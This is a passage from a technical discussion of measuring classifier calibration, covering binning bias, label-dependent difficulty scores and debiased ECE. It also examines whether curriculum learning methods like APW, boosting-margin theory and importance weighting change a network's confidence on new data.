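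Forecasting researchers call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated one forecast that used all the available information and a second that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first forecast and 6.96 for the exaggerated one. For the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

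*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) shows that even a perfect forecast of supermarket sales looks too high for every product that sold nothing that day, because expected sales are above zero. Tichy recommends grouping cases by the forecast and then comparing the outcomes. Binning by confidence does this, but also grouping examples by difficulty introduces the error if the measure of difficulty uses the outcome.

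Ranking test examples by the network's loss has nearly the same effect as labelling its wrong answers "hard". At confidence 0.8, a right prediction has a log loss of 0.22 and a wrong one has at least 1.61, so any cut-off between those values separates right from wrong. The margin has the same flaw, since it is negative whenever the prediction is wrong.

Sorting examples by another network's loss does not fully solve the problem, because both networks' errors depend on the same test labels. Suppose 100 blurry photographs look equally like cats, and 80 of them show cats. If two networks both answer "cat" with confidence 0.8 every time, they are wrong on the same 20 photographs, so sorting by the second network's errors has the same effect as sorting by the first's.

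If the difficulty score uses only the input, a network that gives the true probability for every input will have an average gap of zero in every group, apart from chance. If the score uses the test label, the same network can have a large gap.

| Difficulty score for a test example | Uses the test label? | Suitable for grouping? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, margin or correctness of the network under test | Yes | No |
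| Loss or correctness of another network | Yes | No |
| Confidence of another network, trained without the test labels | No | Yes |
| Disagreement among several such networks' predictions | No | Yes |
| Measured property of the input, such as blur or number of answer options | No | Yes |
| Disagreement among people who did not supply the test label | No | Yes |
| Confidence of the network under test | No | Valid, but of little use |

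Grouping examples by the tested network's own confidence is of little use because the groups then resemble the confidence bins and cannot reveal errors that cancel within a bin. The groups would also contain different examples for the curriculum network and its control, which alone might explain a difference in calibration between them. Researchers should therefore use one separate network, or one measured property, to set the same groups for every network in the comparison before looking at the results.

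A curriculum can use labels to rank its training examples by difficulty because calibration isn't measured on those examples. But "hard" may then mean slightly different things in training and evaluation, so a study should report both definitions.

### How much error arises by chance

Even a perfectly calibrated network has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. In each bin the accuracy is a little too high or too low by chance, and ECE counts both as errors. With n predictions spread evenly over M bins, each with accuracy around p, the ECE expected from chance alone is roughly

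0.8 × √(p(1 − p) × M / n).

The square root is the typical chance error in a bin's accuracy, and multiplying by 0.8 converts it to an average absolute error. With 80% accuracy, 10,000 predictions and 15 bins, the formula gives 0.012. A reported improvement from 0.015 to 0.012 would therefore be weak evidence of better calibration.

Chance affects ECE more in small groups and hard groups. If the network were perfectly calibrated on the 800 easy and 200 hard examples above, and each group were spread evenly over 15 bins, the expected ECE would be about 0.02 for the easy examples and 0.11 for the hard ones. Comparing these figures would make the network seem much worse calibrated on hard examples, when the difference comes only from sample size and accuracy.

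Fewer bins reduce this chance error but let more overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within each bin. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. In their simulations, tests needed more than 10,000 predictions to reliably detect a calibration error of 0.02. With fewer than 500 predictions, the tests could detect only errors above 0.10.

The bias in measured ECE is larger for well-calibrated networks than for badly calibrated ones, so comparing two networks on the same test set does not remove it. If a curriculum reduced the true gap in every bin from 0.05 to zero, the ECE measured on 10,000 predictions would fall only from about 0.05 to about 0.012, understating the improvement.

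Debiased estimates subtract the part due to chance. For the squared gap, the correction in each bin is

(conf − acc)² − acc(1 − acc) / (|B_m| − 1).

*Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) uses this kind of estimate for medical predictions and notes that meteorologists had proposed it earlier. In the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 in the table of 200 predictions, the squared gap is 0.0225 and the correction is 0.0126, so more than half of the apparent squared error could be due to chance. Over all five bins, the weighted average drops from 0.0050 to 0.0001. The network may still be miscalibrated. In the top bin, a confidence of 0.97 implies 3 errors in 100, but there were 9, which is unlikely to be chance. The small bins are so noisy that their corrections cancel out this evidence in the average.

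ECE uses absolute gaps, which have no equally simple correction. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) treats each bin's accuracy as a draw from a normal distribution, estimates how much the random variation inflates ECE, and subtracts that amount. The paper calls this method heuristic. Berta and colleagues avoid bins by fitting an adjustment to the probabilities on part of the test data and measuring how much it helps on the rest. Their estimate is too low on average, because a fitted adjustment is never perfect. They also prove that an unbiased estimate is impossible even in a very simple setting.

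A simulation can show whether a group's ECE is larger than chance would produce. The tester keeps the network's confidences but draws each prediction's correctness at random, so that a prediction with confidence 0.8 is correct 80% of the time. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the range of ECEs for a perfectly calibrated network. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, a group of 25 questions had an ECE of 0.154, but the 95th percentile of the simulated ECEs was 0.195, so the result could easily be chance. The 270 questions with twelve options had an ECE of 0.225, far above their simulated 95th percentile of 0.036.

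Bootstrap intervals show how much a measurement would vary with a different sample of test examples. The tester draws n examples at random from the n available, allowing repeats, and recomputes the measure, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For ECE, the interval tends to be too high because resampling adds chance error to the error already present in the test sample. The pooled ECE of 0.073 in the same study had an interval from 0.062 to 0.103, which extends much further above the estimate than below it. The signed gap of a difficulty group does not have this problem, since chance raises it as often as it lowers it. However, errors can still cancel within the group, so it is useful to report a debiased calibration error alongside the signed gap for each group.

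To compare a curriculum with its control, the tester should score both networks on the same examples in each resample and record the difference. Suppose each network gets half of 200 hard examples right, and they differ in correctness on only 20 of them. If the tester treated the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 0.05. Pairing reduces it to about 0.022, because both networks get the same result on the other 180 examples. A paired interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test examples. Training either network again from a different random start could also change the result, so the comparison needs several training runs of each.

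## What has been proved about confidence under easy-first weighting

*Adaptively Point-weighting Curriculum Learning* (2025) introduces APW, a method that weights every training example and changes the weights as the network learns. Its theoretical analysis suggests that APW makes a network more confident on easy training examples and, as a result, on easy test examples. According to the paper, earlier work on curricula had not analysed this.

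An earlier paper, *Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, also uses the current network's loss to adjust each example's difficulty, but its theorem is about training speed. For a non-linear model with two classes, the expected rate of convergence is higher for examples on which the best possible model has a low loss, and higher for examples on which the current model has a high loss. The most useful example is therefore one that is easy in principle but that the network hasn't learned yet. A practitioner can use this result to choose training examples, but not to predict how confident the trained network will be.

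### Which examples count as easy

APW calls an example easy or hard by comparing its loss with a threshold. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class. With the threshold at log 2, or about 0.69, an example is easy when

−log p ≤ log 2, which means p ≥ 0.5.

Probabilities add up to 1, so no other class can have a higher probability than the true class. The network therefore already classifies every easy example correctly, apart from exact ties.

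Some correct predictions still count as hard. If the network gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.45 for cat, 0.30 for fox and 0.25 for dog, it predicts "cat", but the loss is 0.80, so the example counts as hard. This is more common with many classes, where a probability of 0.3 can be much higher than any other. With a lower threshold of 0.1, only examples with p above about 0.90 are easy. If the threshold were raised to log 4, examples with p as low as 0.25 would count as easy, including some that the network gets wrong.

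Grammar determined which of Elman's sentences were simple, and that didn't change during training. In APW, an example's difficulty depends on the network, so it can change from one pass through the data to the next.

### How the weights move from easy to hard

Early in training, APW raises the weights of easy examples so that the network learns the broad pattern of the data. Later, it raises the weights of hard examples. A simpler rule than APW's own illustrates this. When fewer than half of the examples are easy, the rule multiplies the weight of each easy example by 1.5. Otherwise, it multiplies the weight of each hard example by 1.5. After each update, it divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1.

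A training set might contain ten examples, of which four are easy at the start, three become easy after the first update, and three stay hard.

| Examples | Start | After update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four that are easy from the start | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.095 |
| Three that become easy after update 1 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.063 |
| Three that stay hard | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.143 |

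In the first update, the easy weights rise to 0.15 and the total to 1.2, so dividing by the total gives each easy example a weight of 0.15/1.2 = 0.125. By the second update, seven examples are easy, and the rule starts to shift weight toward the hard ones. After the third update, even the examples that were easy from the start have less weight than they began with. If the finished network is more confident on those examples, it must be because of something it learned early and kept.

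Bengio and colleagues' definition of a curriculum ends with equal weights on all examples. This rule goes further, eventually giving the most weight to the examples that are hardest for the network, so its late phase resembles boosting.

Boosting trains a series of simple classifiers, each on reweighted data, and combines them by a weighted vote. Its best-known version, AdaBoost, favours hard examples from the first update. If a classifier's weighted error rate is ε, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each example it got wrong by e^α and the weight of each example it got right by e^(−α), where

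α = ½ log((1 − ε)/ε).

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With ten equally weighted examples and three mistakes, α is 0.42. Each mistake's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.167, and each correct example's weight falls to 0.071. The three mistakes now make up half of the total weight.

APW's analysis uses theory from boosting to draw conclusions about test data from training data. Researchers have also measured the calibration of boosted classifiers, so we can check the effect of large training margins on calibration.

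### Confidence on training examples

A result about training loss is easy to turn into one about training confidence. Since the loss is −log p, the true-class probability is p = e^(−loss). For a group of examples,

average p ≥ e^(−average loss),

because e^(−x) is a convex function (its graph curves upwards, so averaging its values gives at least its value at the average). If the average loss on a group of easy training examples falls from 0.36 to 0.11, the guaranteed average probability of the true class rises from 0.70 to 0.90. On easy examples the true class is also the predicted class, so this is the network's confidence.

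The same step doesn't work for examples that the network gets wrong. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.1 for cat, 0.8 for fox and 0.1 for dog. Its confidence is 0.8, which is the probability it gives to the wrong answer. If more training raises the probability of cat to 0.3 and lowers that of fox to 0.6, the true-class probability rises but confidence falls. On a hard example, better fitting can first lower confidence and then raise it once the prediction becomes correct.

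This is one reason the APW theorems give little information about hard examples. Another is that some examples that stay hard can also meet the condition behind the result on training confidence. The result therefore doesn't establish the combination of higher confidence on easy cases and lower confidence on hard ones, which would help a network with the hard-easy effect.

### From training data to test data

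APW's analysis relies for the step to test data on *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998), which sought to explain why boosted classifiers keep improving after they stop making mistakes on the training set. On a dataset of letters of the alphabet, AdaBoost reached zero training error after five decision trees, but test error fell from 8.4% at that point to 3.1% after 1,000 trees.

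Their explanation uses a vote margin, the share of the weighted vote for the true class minus the largest share for any wrong class. It lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the classifier is right. After five trees, about 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5. After 100 trees, none did, although the training error had not changed.

For two classes and a finite set H of possible base classifiers, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

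test error ≤ (share of training examples with vote margin ≤ θ) + O(√((log m · log|H| / θ² + log(1/δ)) / m))

for every θ above 0 and every weighted vote. The training examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the test data.

The proof replaces the full vote with a small random one, in which N base classifiers vote equally. Each is drawn at random with a probability equal to its weight in the full vote. On any one example, the chance that the small vote's margin is above the full vote's by θ/2 or more is at most e^(−Nθ²/8). With N = 100 and θ = 0.5, that is 0.04. So a full vote with a large margin nearly always agrees with the small one. There are at most |H|^N small votes, few enough to guarantee that results on the training set are close to results on new data for all of them at once. This guarantee extends to the full vote because the small votes approximate it. A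 larger N makes the approximation closer but gives more small votes to cover, so N is chosen to balance these two sources of error.

The guarantee is weak in practice. With a million possible base classifiers, θ = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the full bound adds about 0.35 to the training share for 10,000 training examples and 0.17 for 50,000. Lowering θ to 0.125 with 50,000 examples raises the added amount to 0.57. Schapire and colleagues call the bounds "very loose" and say that AdaBoost does much better than the bounds predict.

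Neural networks need a more general version, because they aren't votes over a fixed set of classifiers. Schapire and colleagues give one for any class of real-valued functions. It uses what they call a sloppy cover, a smaller set of functions such that every function in the original class has a close match in the set. The match has to be within a tolerance on all but a small fraction of the examples. If 𝒩 is the largest number of functions that such a cover needs on 2m examples, with a tolerance of θ/2 and a fraction of ε/8, then the chance that any function's test error exceeds its share of training margins at or below θ by more than ε is at most

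2𝒩 · e^(−ε²m/32).

With 50,000 training examples and ε = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 0.02, so the bound is useless once the cover contains 25 functions. With ε = 0.1, the limit rises to about 3 million functions. But if a network is flexible enough to fit any labelling of the examples with a good margin, the size of its cover grows exponentially with the number of examples, and faster than the exponential factor shrinks. The theorem is still true for such a network, but it guarantees nothing. A useful result requires restricting the network, for example by limiting the size of its weights.

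Such a restriction matters especially for confidence. Doubling all the logits makes the network more confident and doubles every margin measured in logits. It also doubles the distances between the functions in the class, so covering them with the same tolerance takes as many functions as covering the original class with half the tolerance. The larger margins therefore don't improve the guarantee. Vote margins don't have this problem because the weights in the vote always add up to 1.

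The same argument works for confidence if the threshold moves from zero to some probability t. The share of test examples with a true-class probability of at most t is no larger than the share of training examples at or below t + θ, plus ε. In this precise sense, high confidence on training data can carry over to new data. But the bound does not depend on how the training examples were weighted. Schapire and colleagues point out that their main theorems hold for every weighted vote, regardless of how it was computed. A curriculum gets a better guarantee only if it produces larger training margins than ordinary training, and an anti-curriculum that produced the same margins would get the same guarantee.

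Larger training margins also don't always lower test error in practice. Schapire and colleagues describe an experiment by Breiman in which a change to the vote increased the margin of every training example, but test error still went up. The dataset had only 351 examples, too few for the bounds to apply, so the result doesn't contradict the theory.

### What large margins did to calibration in boosting

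AdaBoost has a guarantee on training margins as well. If every base classifier has a weighted error rate of ε, then after T rounds the share of training examples with a vote margin of at most θ is at most

(2√(ε^(1−θ) · (1 − ε)^(1+θ)))^T.

Schapire and colleagues prove this by giving each example a penalty that is at least 1 whenever its margin is θ or less. The average penalty is therefore at least the share of such examples, and AdaBoost's weight updates make that average equal to the expression above. With ε = 0.3 and θ = 0.1, each round multiplies the bound by 0.956, so the bound is 1.1% after 100 rounds. With θ = 0.3, the factor is above 1, so the bound is useless.

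Boosted classifiers can have large training margins and still be poorly calibrated. In *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012) boosted decision trees on eight two-class problems and compared the predicted values with outcomes on large independent test sets. On seven problems, the predictions stayed away from 0 and 1 even where the outcome was nearly certain, so the classifiers were underconfident in those cases. More rounds of boosting made this worse on the one problem they tracked over time.

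Their explanation, which goes back to the 1998 paper, is that AdaBoost reduces the margin on easy examples to increase it on those near the boundary between classes. Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to the predictions on separate data, reduced the average cross-entropy on the test sets from 0.484 to 0.380.

If emphasis on hard examples makes a classifier underconfident on easy ones, easy-first weighting might correct it, but the same kinds of trees became overconfident when Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana boosted them with log loss instead of AdaBoost's exponential loss. The trees soon separated the two classes perfectly on the training data, and their predictions moved too close to 0 and 1. Calibration was poor again, and average cross-entropy was 0.499, slightly worse than AdaBoost's before any correction. Neural networks also usually train on log loss, and large ones can fit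 their training sets perfectly, so the log-loss result is probably the better guide for them, although boosted trees are a different kind of model.

### Higher confidence is not the same as better calibration

Even if a curriculum raised confidence on easy test examples without changing accuracy, calibration on those examples would improve only if the classifier had been underconfident on them and the increase was less than twice the original gap between accuracy and confidence. For example, if accuracy is 0.90 and confidence starts at 0.86, raising confidence improves calibration as long as it stays below 0.94.

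A bound on true-class probabilities does not show whether a network is underconfident. Suppose a theorem guarantees that at least 95% of test examples have a true-class probability above 0.6. One network could make every prediction with a confidence of 0.61 and be right 95% of the time, which makes it underconfident by 0.34. Another could be equally accurate with a confidence of 0.99, which makes it overconfident by 0.04. Both satisfy the guarantee, because it sets a minimum for confidence in right answers but doesn't limit confidence in wrong ones.

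Another problem is that APW's definition of "easy" depends on the outcome. With the threshold at log 2, it includes only test examples that the classifier gets right, so any increase in confidence on them looks like an improvement.

In the earlier example, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right. Suppose there are only two classes, and a new training method raises confidence to 0.9 on all 100 cases without changing any predictions.

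| Group | Accuracy | Gap at confidence 0.8 | Gap at confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy" (true-class probability at least 0.5) | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| "Hard" (the rest) | 0.00 | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| All cases | 0.80 | 0.00 | +0.10 |

The method halves the apparent underconfidence on easy cases but makes the network overconfident. Its Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.17 and its log loss from 0.50 to 0.54. If confidence rose only on the 80 cases that the network gets right, the network would instead become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A theorem about the easy group alone is consistent with both outcomes. Distinguishing them would require a theorem that also covers confidence on the other 20 cases.

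If difficulty is defined without using the test label, higher confidence on easy cases could improve some networks' calibration. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) examined ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer, on ImageNet. It grouped photographs by how far the network's top prediction was ahead of the alternatives, which requires no label. The network looked nearly perfectly calibrated overall and on photographs where the lead was small, but it was systematically underconfident where the lead was large. More confidence on easy cases would help such a network, and the paper's method raises it there after training.

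The same change would harm calibration in other networks. Guo and colleagues' ResNet was overconfident, and using a smaller network may not prevent this. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* cites an analysis by Bai and colleagues showing that having too many parameters is not the only cause of overconfidence. If a network is already overconfident on easy held-out cases, a curriculum that works exactly as the APW analysis suggests would worsen its calibration on them. Predicting the effect therefore requires knowing whether ordinary training leaves the network overconfident or underconfident, which the theorems don't establish.

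### What the APW experiments can and cannot test

The experiments in *Adaptively Point-weighting Curriculum Learning* don't fill this gap because they don't report ECE. Higher accuracy wouldn't establish better calibration, as Guo and colleagues found with their ResNet. A growing share of easy examples wouldn't establish it either, because an example counts as easy once its true-class probability passes 0.5, whether it ends up at 0.55 or 0.99.

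The APW experiments also included no random-order control and no anti-curriculum. A difference between APW and ordinary training could therefore come from the order of the examples, from changing the weights at all, or from the extra weight on hard examples late in training. This is a serious concern because ranking examples by difficulty contributed so little in Wu and colleagues' standard training runs.

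A variant of the method, M-APW, adds mixup, which trains the network on blends of two examples, with their labels blended in the same proportion. If an image is 60% cat and 40% dog, the loss is lowest when the network gives cat a probability of 0.6, so mixup discourages extreme confidence. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) cites evidence that intensive mixing can make a network underconfident. If someone measured M-APW's calibration, they would need to compare it with that of a network trained with the same mixup and no curriculum, because a comparison with ordinary training could not separate the effect of the curriculum from that of mixup.

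## Whether training order can change calibration on new data

The APW theorems concern confidence on training examples. For a curriculum to affect calibration on new data, the weights it gives examples early in training would have to change the probabilities the network learns, and some of that change would have to last until training ends. Research on weighted losses and gradient descent covers both conditions fairly well, but the theorems about curricula mostly concern speed and accuracy.

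### Weighting by input or by label

Suppose a network cannot tell apart a group of blurry photographs, of which 70% show cats and 30% show foxes. It has to give them all the same probability of "cat", p. If a curriculum gives every photograph in the group the weight w, their average weighted cross-entropy is

−w · (0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)).

The weight multiplies the whole expression, so the loss is lowest at p = 0.7 for any weight above zero. A curriculum that ranks photographs by blur, or by any other property of the input alone, therefore doesn't change the ideal probabilities, even while the weights are unequal.

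This holds for a model flexible enough to output a separate p for every kind of input. A simpler model has to compromise between them. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of fitting a straight line to curved data. The line can't match the data everywhere, and the weights influence where it is wrong.

Weights that depend on the label change the ideal probabilities of even the most flexible model. If cat photographs have weight 1 and fox photographs have weight v, the loss is lowest at

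p = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3v).

With the foxes at half weight, this is 0.7/0.85 = 0.82, so a model that minimises the weighted loss is overconfident by 0.12.

| Weight of fox photographs | Best probability of "cat" | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | +0.12 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.54 | −0.16 |

Many curricula rank training examples by their loss, which depends on the label. At p = 0.7, each cat photograph in the group has a loss of 0.36 and each fox photograph has a loss of 1.20. An easy-first schedule that leaves out high-loss examples would drop the fox photographs and push p towards 1, while an anti-curriculum would push p down.

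Dropping the examples labelled "fox" is a mistake if the animals really are foxes, because the correct confidence in "cat" is then 0.7. If those 30 labels in 100 are errors, every photograph shows a cat, and a confidence near 1 is correct. The examples labelled "fox" have a loss of 1.20 either way, so a curriculum based on loss alone treats both cases the same way.

Once the weights are equal again, the best probability returns to 0.7. A curriculum, as Bengio and colleagues define it, always ends with equal weights, so any distortion of the target is temporary. A method that still gives more weight to high-loss examples at the end of training, as APW can, trains the network toward a probability below 0.7.

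### What training forgets

When the target returns to 0.7, calibration is restored only if the network's predictions return too, as they always do in some models. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) describes the simplest case, a linear classifier whose loss is strongly convex, meaning its graph is a bowl with a single lowest point. Gradient descent then converges to that point from any starting point. If each step removes 1% of the remaining distance, the gap between two runs with different starting points shrinks to 37% of its original size after 100 steps and to 0.004% after 1,000.

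For such a model, a curriculum only sets the starting point of the final stage, in which all examples are weighted equally. Given enough steps, a classifier trained with a curriculum reaches the same weights as one trained without it, so both have the same confidence on every input.

Linearly separable data are different because the loss has no minimum and the weights grow forever. Even so, Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction of the weights converges from any starting point to that of the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training in this setting as mostly increasing the size of the weights while slowly rotating them towards that direction.

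The limit doesn't depend on example weights either. Late in training, the loss on an example with margin m is close to e^(−m). A weight of 256 changes this to 256 · e^(−m), or about e^(−(m − 5.5)), which has the same effect as lowering the margin by 5.5. That matters a great deal when margins are around 2, but it matters less as margins keep growing, because the 5.5 stays fixed.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, turned this argument into a theorem for linear classifiers. If every weight lies between 1/M and M, then after t steps the distance between the direction of the classifier and the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

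(log n + D + M) / (γ · log t).

Here n is the number of training examples and γ is the largest margin achievable with a weight vector of length 1. D measures the mismatch between the example weights and the influence each example has on the final boundary. The example weights affect only the numerator, so their influence fades as t grows, but slowly. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. D is smallest when the example weights favour examples near the boundary, so by this measure emphasising hard examples is faster than emphasising easy ones.

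These theorems are about the boundary, which determines accuracy, but they also matter for calibration. If two classifiers converge to the same boundary while their weights grow without limit, they eventually make the same predictions on new data with confidence close to 1. Their ECE is then close to their shared error rate, or about 0.10 if 10% of the predictions are wrong. Training order therefore makes no difference to calibration in the limit.

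Byrd and Lipton tested whether deep networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to separate 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, a larger weight on dogs made the network label more test images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the share of images labelled as dogs. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks with the same weights but different random starts agreed slightly less, at 78%. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that the effect of the weights also faded on cats and dogs after 500 passes.

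These experiments counted predicted labels and did not measure confidence. They are still relevant to curricula because the class weights applied throughout training. If even permanent weights lose their effect on the predictions, the temporary weights of a curriculum should lose theirs sooner.

### How an early stage could still matter

Most training stops long before the limit. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. The effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes over the training data to settle, while practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

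Stopping early affects a classifier's confidence even more than its predictions. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that between pass 50 and pass 4,000, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the growing weights made its remaining mistakes more confident. A curriculum that spends much of its training time on a small, easy subset may leave the network at an earlier or later stage of this process than ordinary training does. The network's calibration would then differ even if the order of the examples had no other effect.

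Some forms of regularisation also preserve the effect of example weights. A penalty on large model weights stops them from growing without limit, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the influence of the class weights. Batch normalisation also did, for reasons they could not establish, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. This affects methods that end training with unequal example weights. For a convex loss with a penalty, a curriculum that returns to equal weights still ends at the same minimum as ordinary training.

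Deep networks, however, don't have a convex loss. Their loss can have many low points, and early training may determine which one the network reaches. To look for signs of this, Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, computed gradients, the directions in which each example would move the network's weights. They compared the easiest 10% of their training images with a random subset and with the full set. The average gradient of the random subset was close to that of the full set, but the average gradient of the easy images pointed in a quite different direction. The easy images chosen by three different scoring networks had similar average gradients. They concluded that a curriculum steers the network towards different low points. The evidence is indirect, since they measured the gradients at one already trained network and did not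 compare the final solutions.

Depending on the optimiser, early training can also affect the final classifier. Soudry and colleagues' theorem covers plain gradient descent, but they report follow-up work showing that with AdaGrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, the final direction of the weights can depend on the starting point even for a linear classifier. In their own example, Adam, a related optimiser, did not reach the maximum-margin boundary.

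Label noise is less straightforward. Xu and colleagues show that when a linear classifier cannot separate the training data, the example weights permanently determine part of the solution. But a large network can often fit wrong labels as well as right ones. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, the class weights still had surprisingly little effect in the end. With noisy labels, a curriculum therefore has more opportunity to affect the result if training stops before the network has memorised the wrong ones. An easy-first schedule that introduces mislabelled examples late gives the network less time to learn them, which may be why Wu and colleagues found accuracy gains on noisy data.

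### What theorems about curricula prove

In *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018) proved that easy examples speed up learning in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. They defined an example's difficulty as its loss under the best possible model.

A model with a single parameter shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the best value of the parameter is 0, its current value is 1, and the labels are +d or −d with equal probability. The best model predicts 0 and is always wrong by d, so d² is the difficulty. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the parameter to 0.8 + 0.2d or 0.8 − 0.2d. Its average squared distance from the best value was 1 and becomes

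0.64 + 0.04d².

With d = 0, the step removes 0.36 of the squared distance. With d = 1 it removes 0.32, with d = 3 it achieves nothing on average, and with d = 4 it makes the model worse. Hard examples move the parameter in inconsistent directions, and the resulting noise cancels some or all of the progress. (The abstract of the paper gives the relation the wrong way round, as if convergence were faster on harder examples, but the theorem and its proof are clear.)

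*Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions* (Weinshall and Amir, 2018) extended the result to classifiers trained with the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's margin reaches 1 and grows steadily below that. Both papers are about training speed. Weinshall and Amir chose convex problems in which training without a curriculum reaches the best solution anyway, so the order can only change how quickly the model gets there. Neither loss provides the kind of confidence that calibration requires. Linear regression has no classes, and the hinge loss isn't proper. If an example has a 70% chance of being "cat", the expected hinge loss is lowest when the model decides firmly for "cat", so training doesn't push its output towards 0.7.

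Hacohen and Weinshall analysed whether a curriculum changes which model is best. They define an example's utility as e^(−loss) and the best model as the one with the highest average utility. Selecting examples by a curriculum changes this average by the covariance between an example's utility and its chance of selection. They assume that the best model also has the highest covariance, which means that the curriculum favours examples on which that model does well. Under this assumption, the same model remains best under the curriculum, and its advantage over every other model is at least as large as before.

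A more pronounced optimum might be easier to find, but it need not be calibrated. With cross-entropy, e^(−loss) is the probability that the model assigns to the true class. On the blurry photographs, a probability of 0.7 for "cat" yields an average utility of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a probability of 1 yields 0.70. Overconfidence therefore increases the utility, so preserving its optimum does not protect calibration. Their experiments measured only speed and accuracy.

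The assumption behind a curriculum's benefits can also fail in a simple network. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) uses statistical physics to calculate how well a small "student" network learns a rule from a "teacher". When the student sees each example once, a curriculum speeds up learning modestly. When it trains to convergence on each stage in turn with a standard loss, the curriculum gives no benefit on new data, which is consistent with the forgetting argument. Adding a penalty for moving away from the previous stage's weights helps the student retain what it learned from the easy examples, and its test performance can improve considerably. The study covers speed and accuracy, but the same penalty could also give a curriculum a lasting effect on confidence, whether helpful or harmful.

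Whether easy examples should come first at all depends on the data, according to Zhou and Wu (2021), in *Which Samples Should be Learned First*. They assume that an ideal training set has a certain mix of difficulties, and they derive the weight that would turn the actual mix into the ideal one:

weight at difficulty d = ideal share at d / actual share at d.

If the ideal set is half easy and half hard but the actual set is 80% easy, easy examples should have a weight of 0.625 and hard ones a weight of 2.5. If the set has too many hard examples, the easy ones should get more weight. If it has too many examples of medium difficulty, the easy and hard ones should get more weight, and if it has too few, the medium ones should. Zhou and Wu acknowledge that it is nearly impossible to infer the ideal mix for a real task, so the formula is more useful for explaining why different schemes succeed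 on different data than for choosing one.

This weighting is meant to lower prediction error, but it can harm calibration if difficulty depends on the label. In one of Zhou and Wu's examples, rare classes count as hard, and each training example is weighted by the reciprocal of its class's share. Suppose 10% of X-rays show disease, so diseased cases get nine times the weight of healthy ones. For a patient whose true risk is 10%, the weighted loss is lowest at a predicted risk of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 50%. If those weights stay in place, the network's predicted probabilities of disease will be far too high for ordinary patients.

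### A bound on calibration error

Morosini and colleagues proved a bound that is about calibration itself. For a classifier with K classes,

ECE ≤ (K − 1) · E[e^(−m)],

where E is the average over examples and m is the robust margin. This is the smallest margin that the true class has anywhere within a fixed small distance of the input, so it is large only if the network gets both the image and all slightly altered versions of it right by a wide margin.

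The proof has four steps:

1. ECE is at most the average of |correct − confidence| over single predictions, because averaging within bins can only cancel errors.
2. For each prediction, |correct − confidence| is at most 1 minus the probability of the true class. The two are equal when the prediction is right. When it is wrong, the confidence is the probability of one wrong class, which can't exceed the total for all wrong classes.
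3. The softmax formula implies that 1 minus the true-class probability is at most (K − 1) times e^(−margin). For the cat photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0, the margin is 2, so the limit is 2 × e^(−2) = 0.27, and the actual value is 0.16.
4. The robust margin is never larger than the ordinary margin, so replacing one with the other can only raise the limit.

The bound holds for new data as well as training data, but a few confident mistakes can make it useless. Suppose that 5% of test examples have a margin of −3. Each has a term of e^3 = 20.1, so together they add 0.05 × 20.1 = 1.004 to the average, even if the other 95% add nothing. The bound is then above 1 with two classes and above 9 with ten, although ECE can never exceed 1. If the network is right on the other 95% with confidence close to 1, its actual ECE is at most about 0.05. Morosini and colleagues note that the bound can exceed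 1 and do not claim that it is tight.

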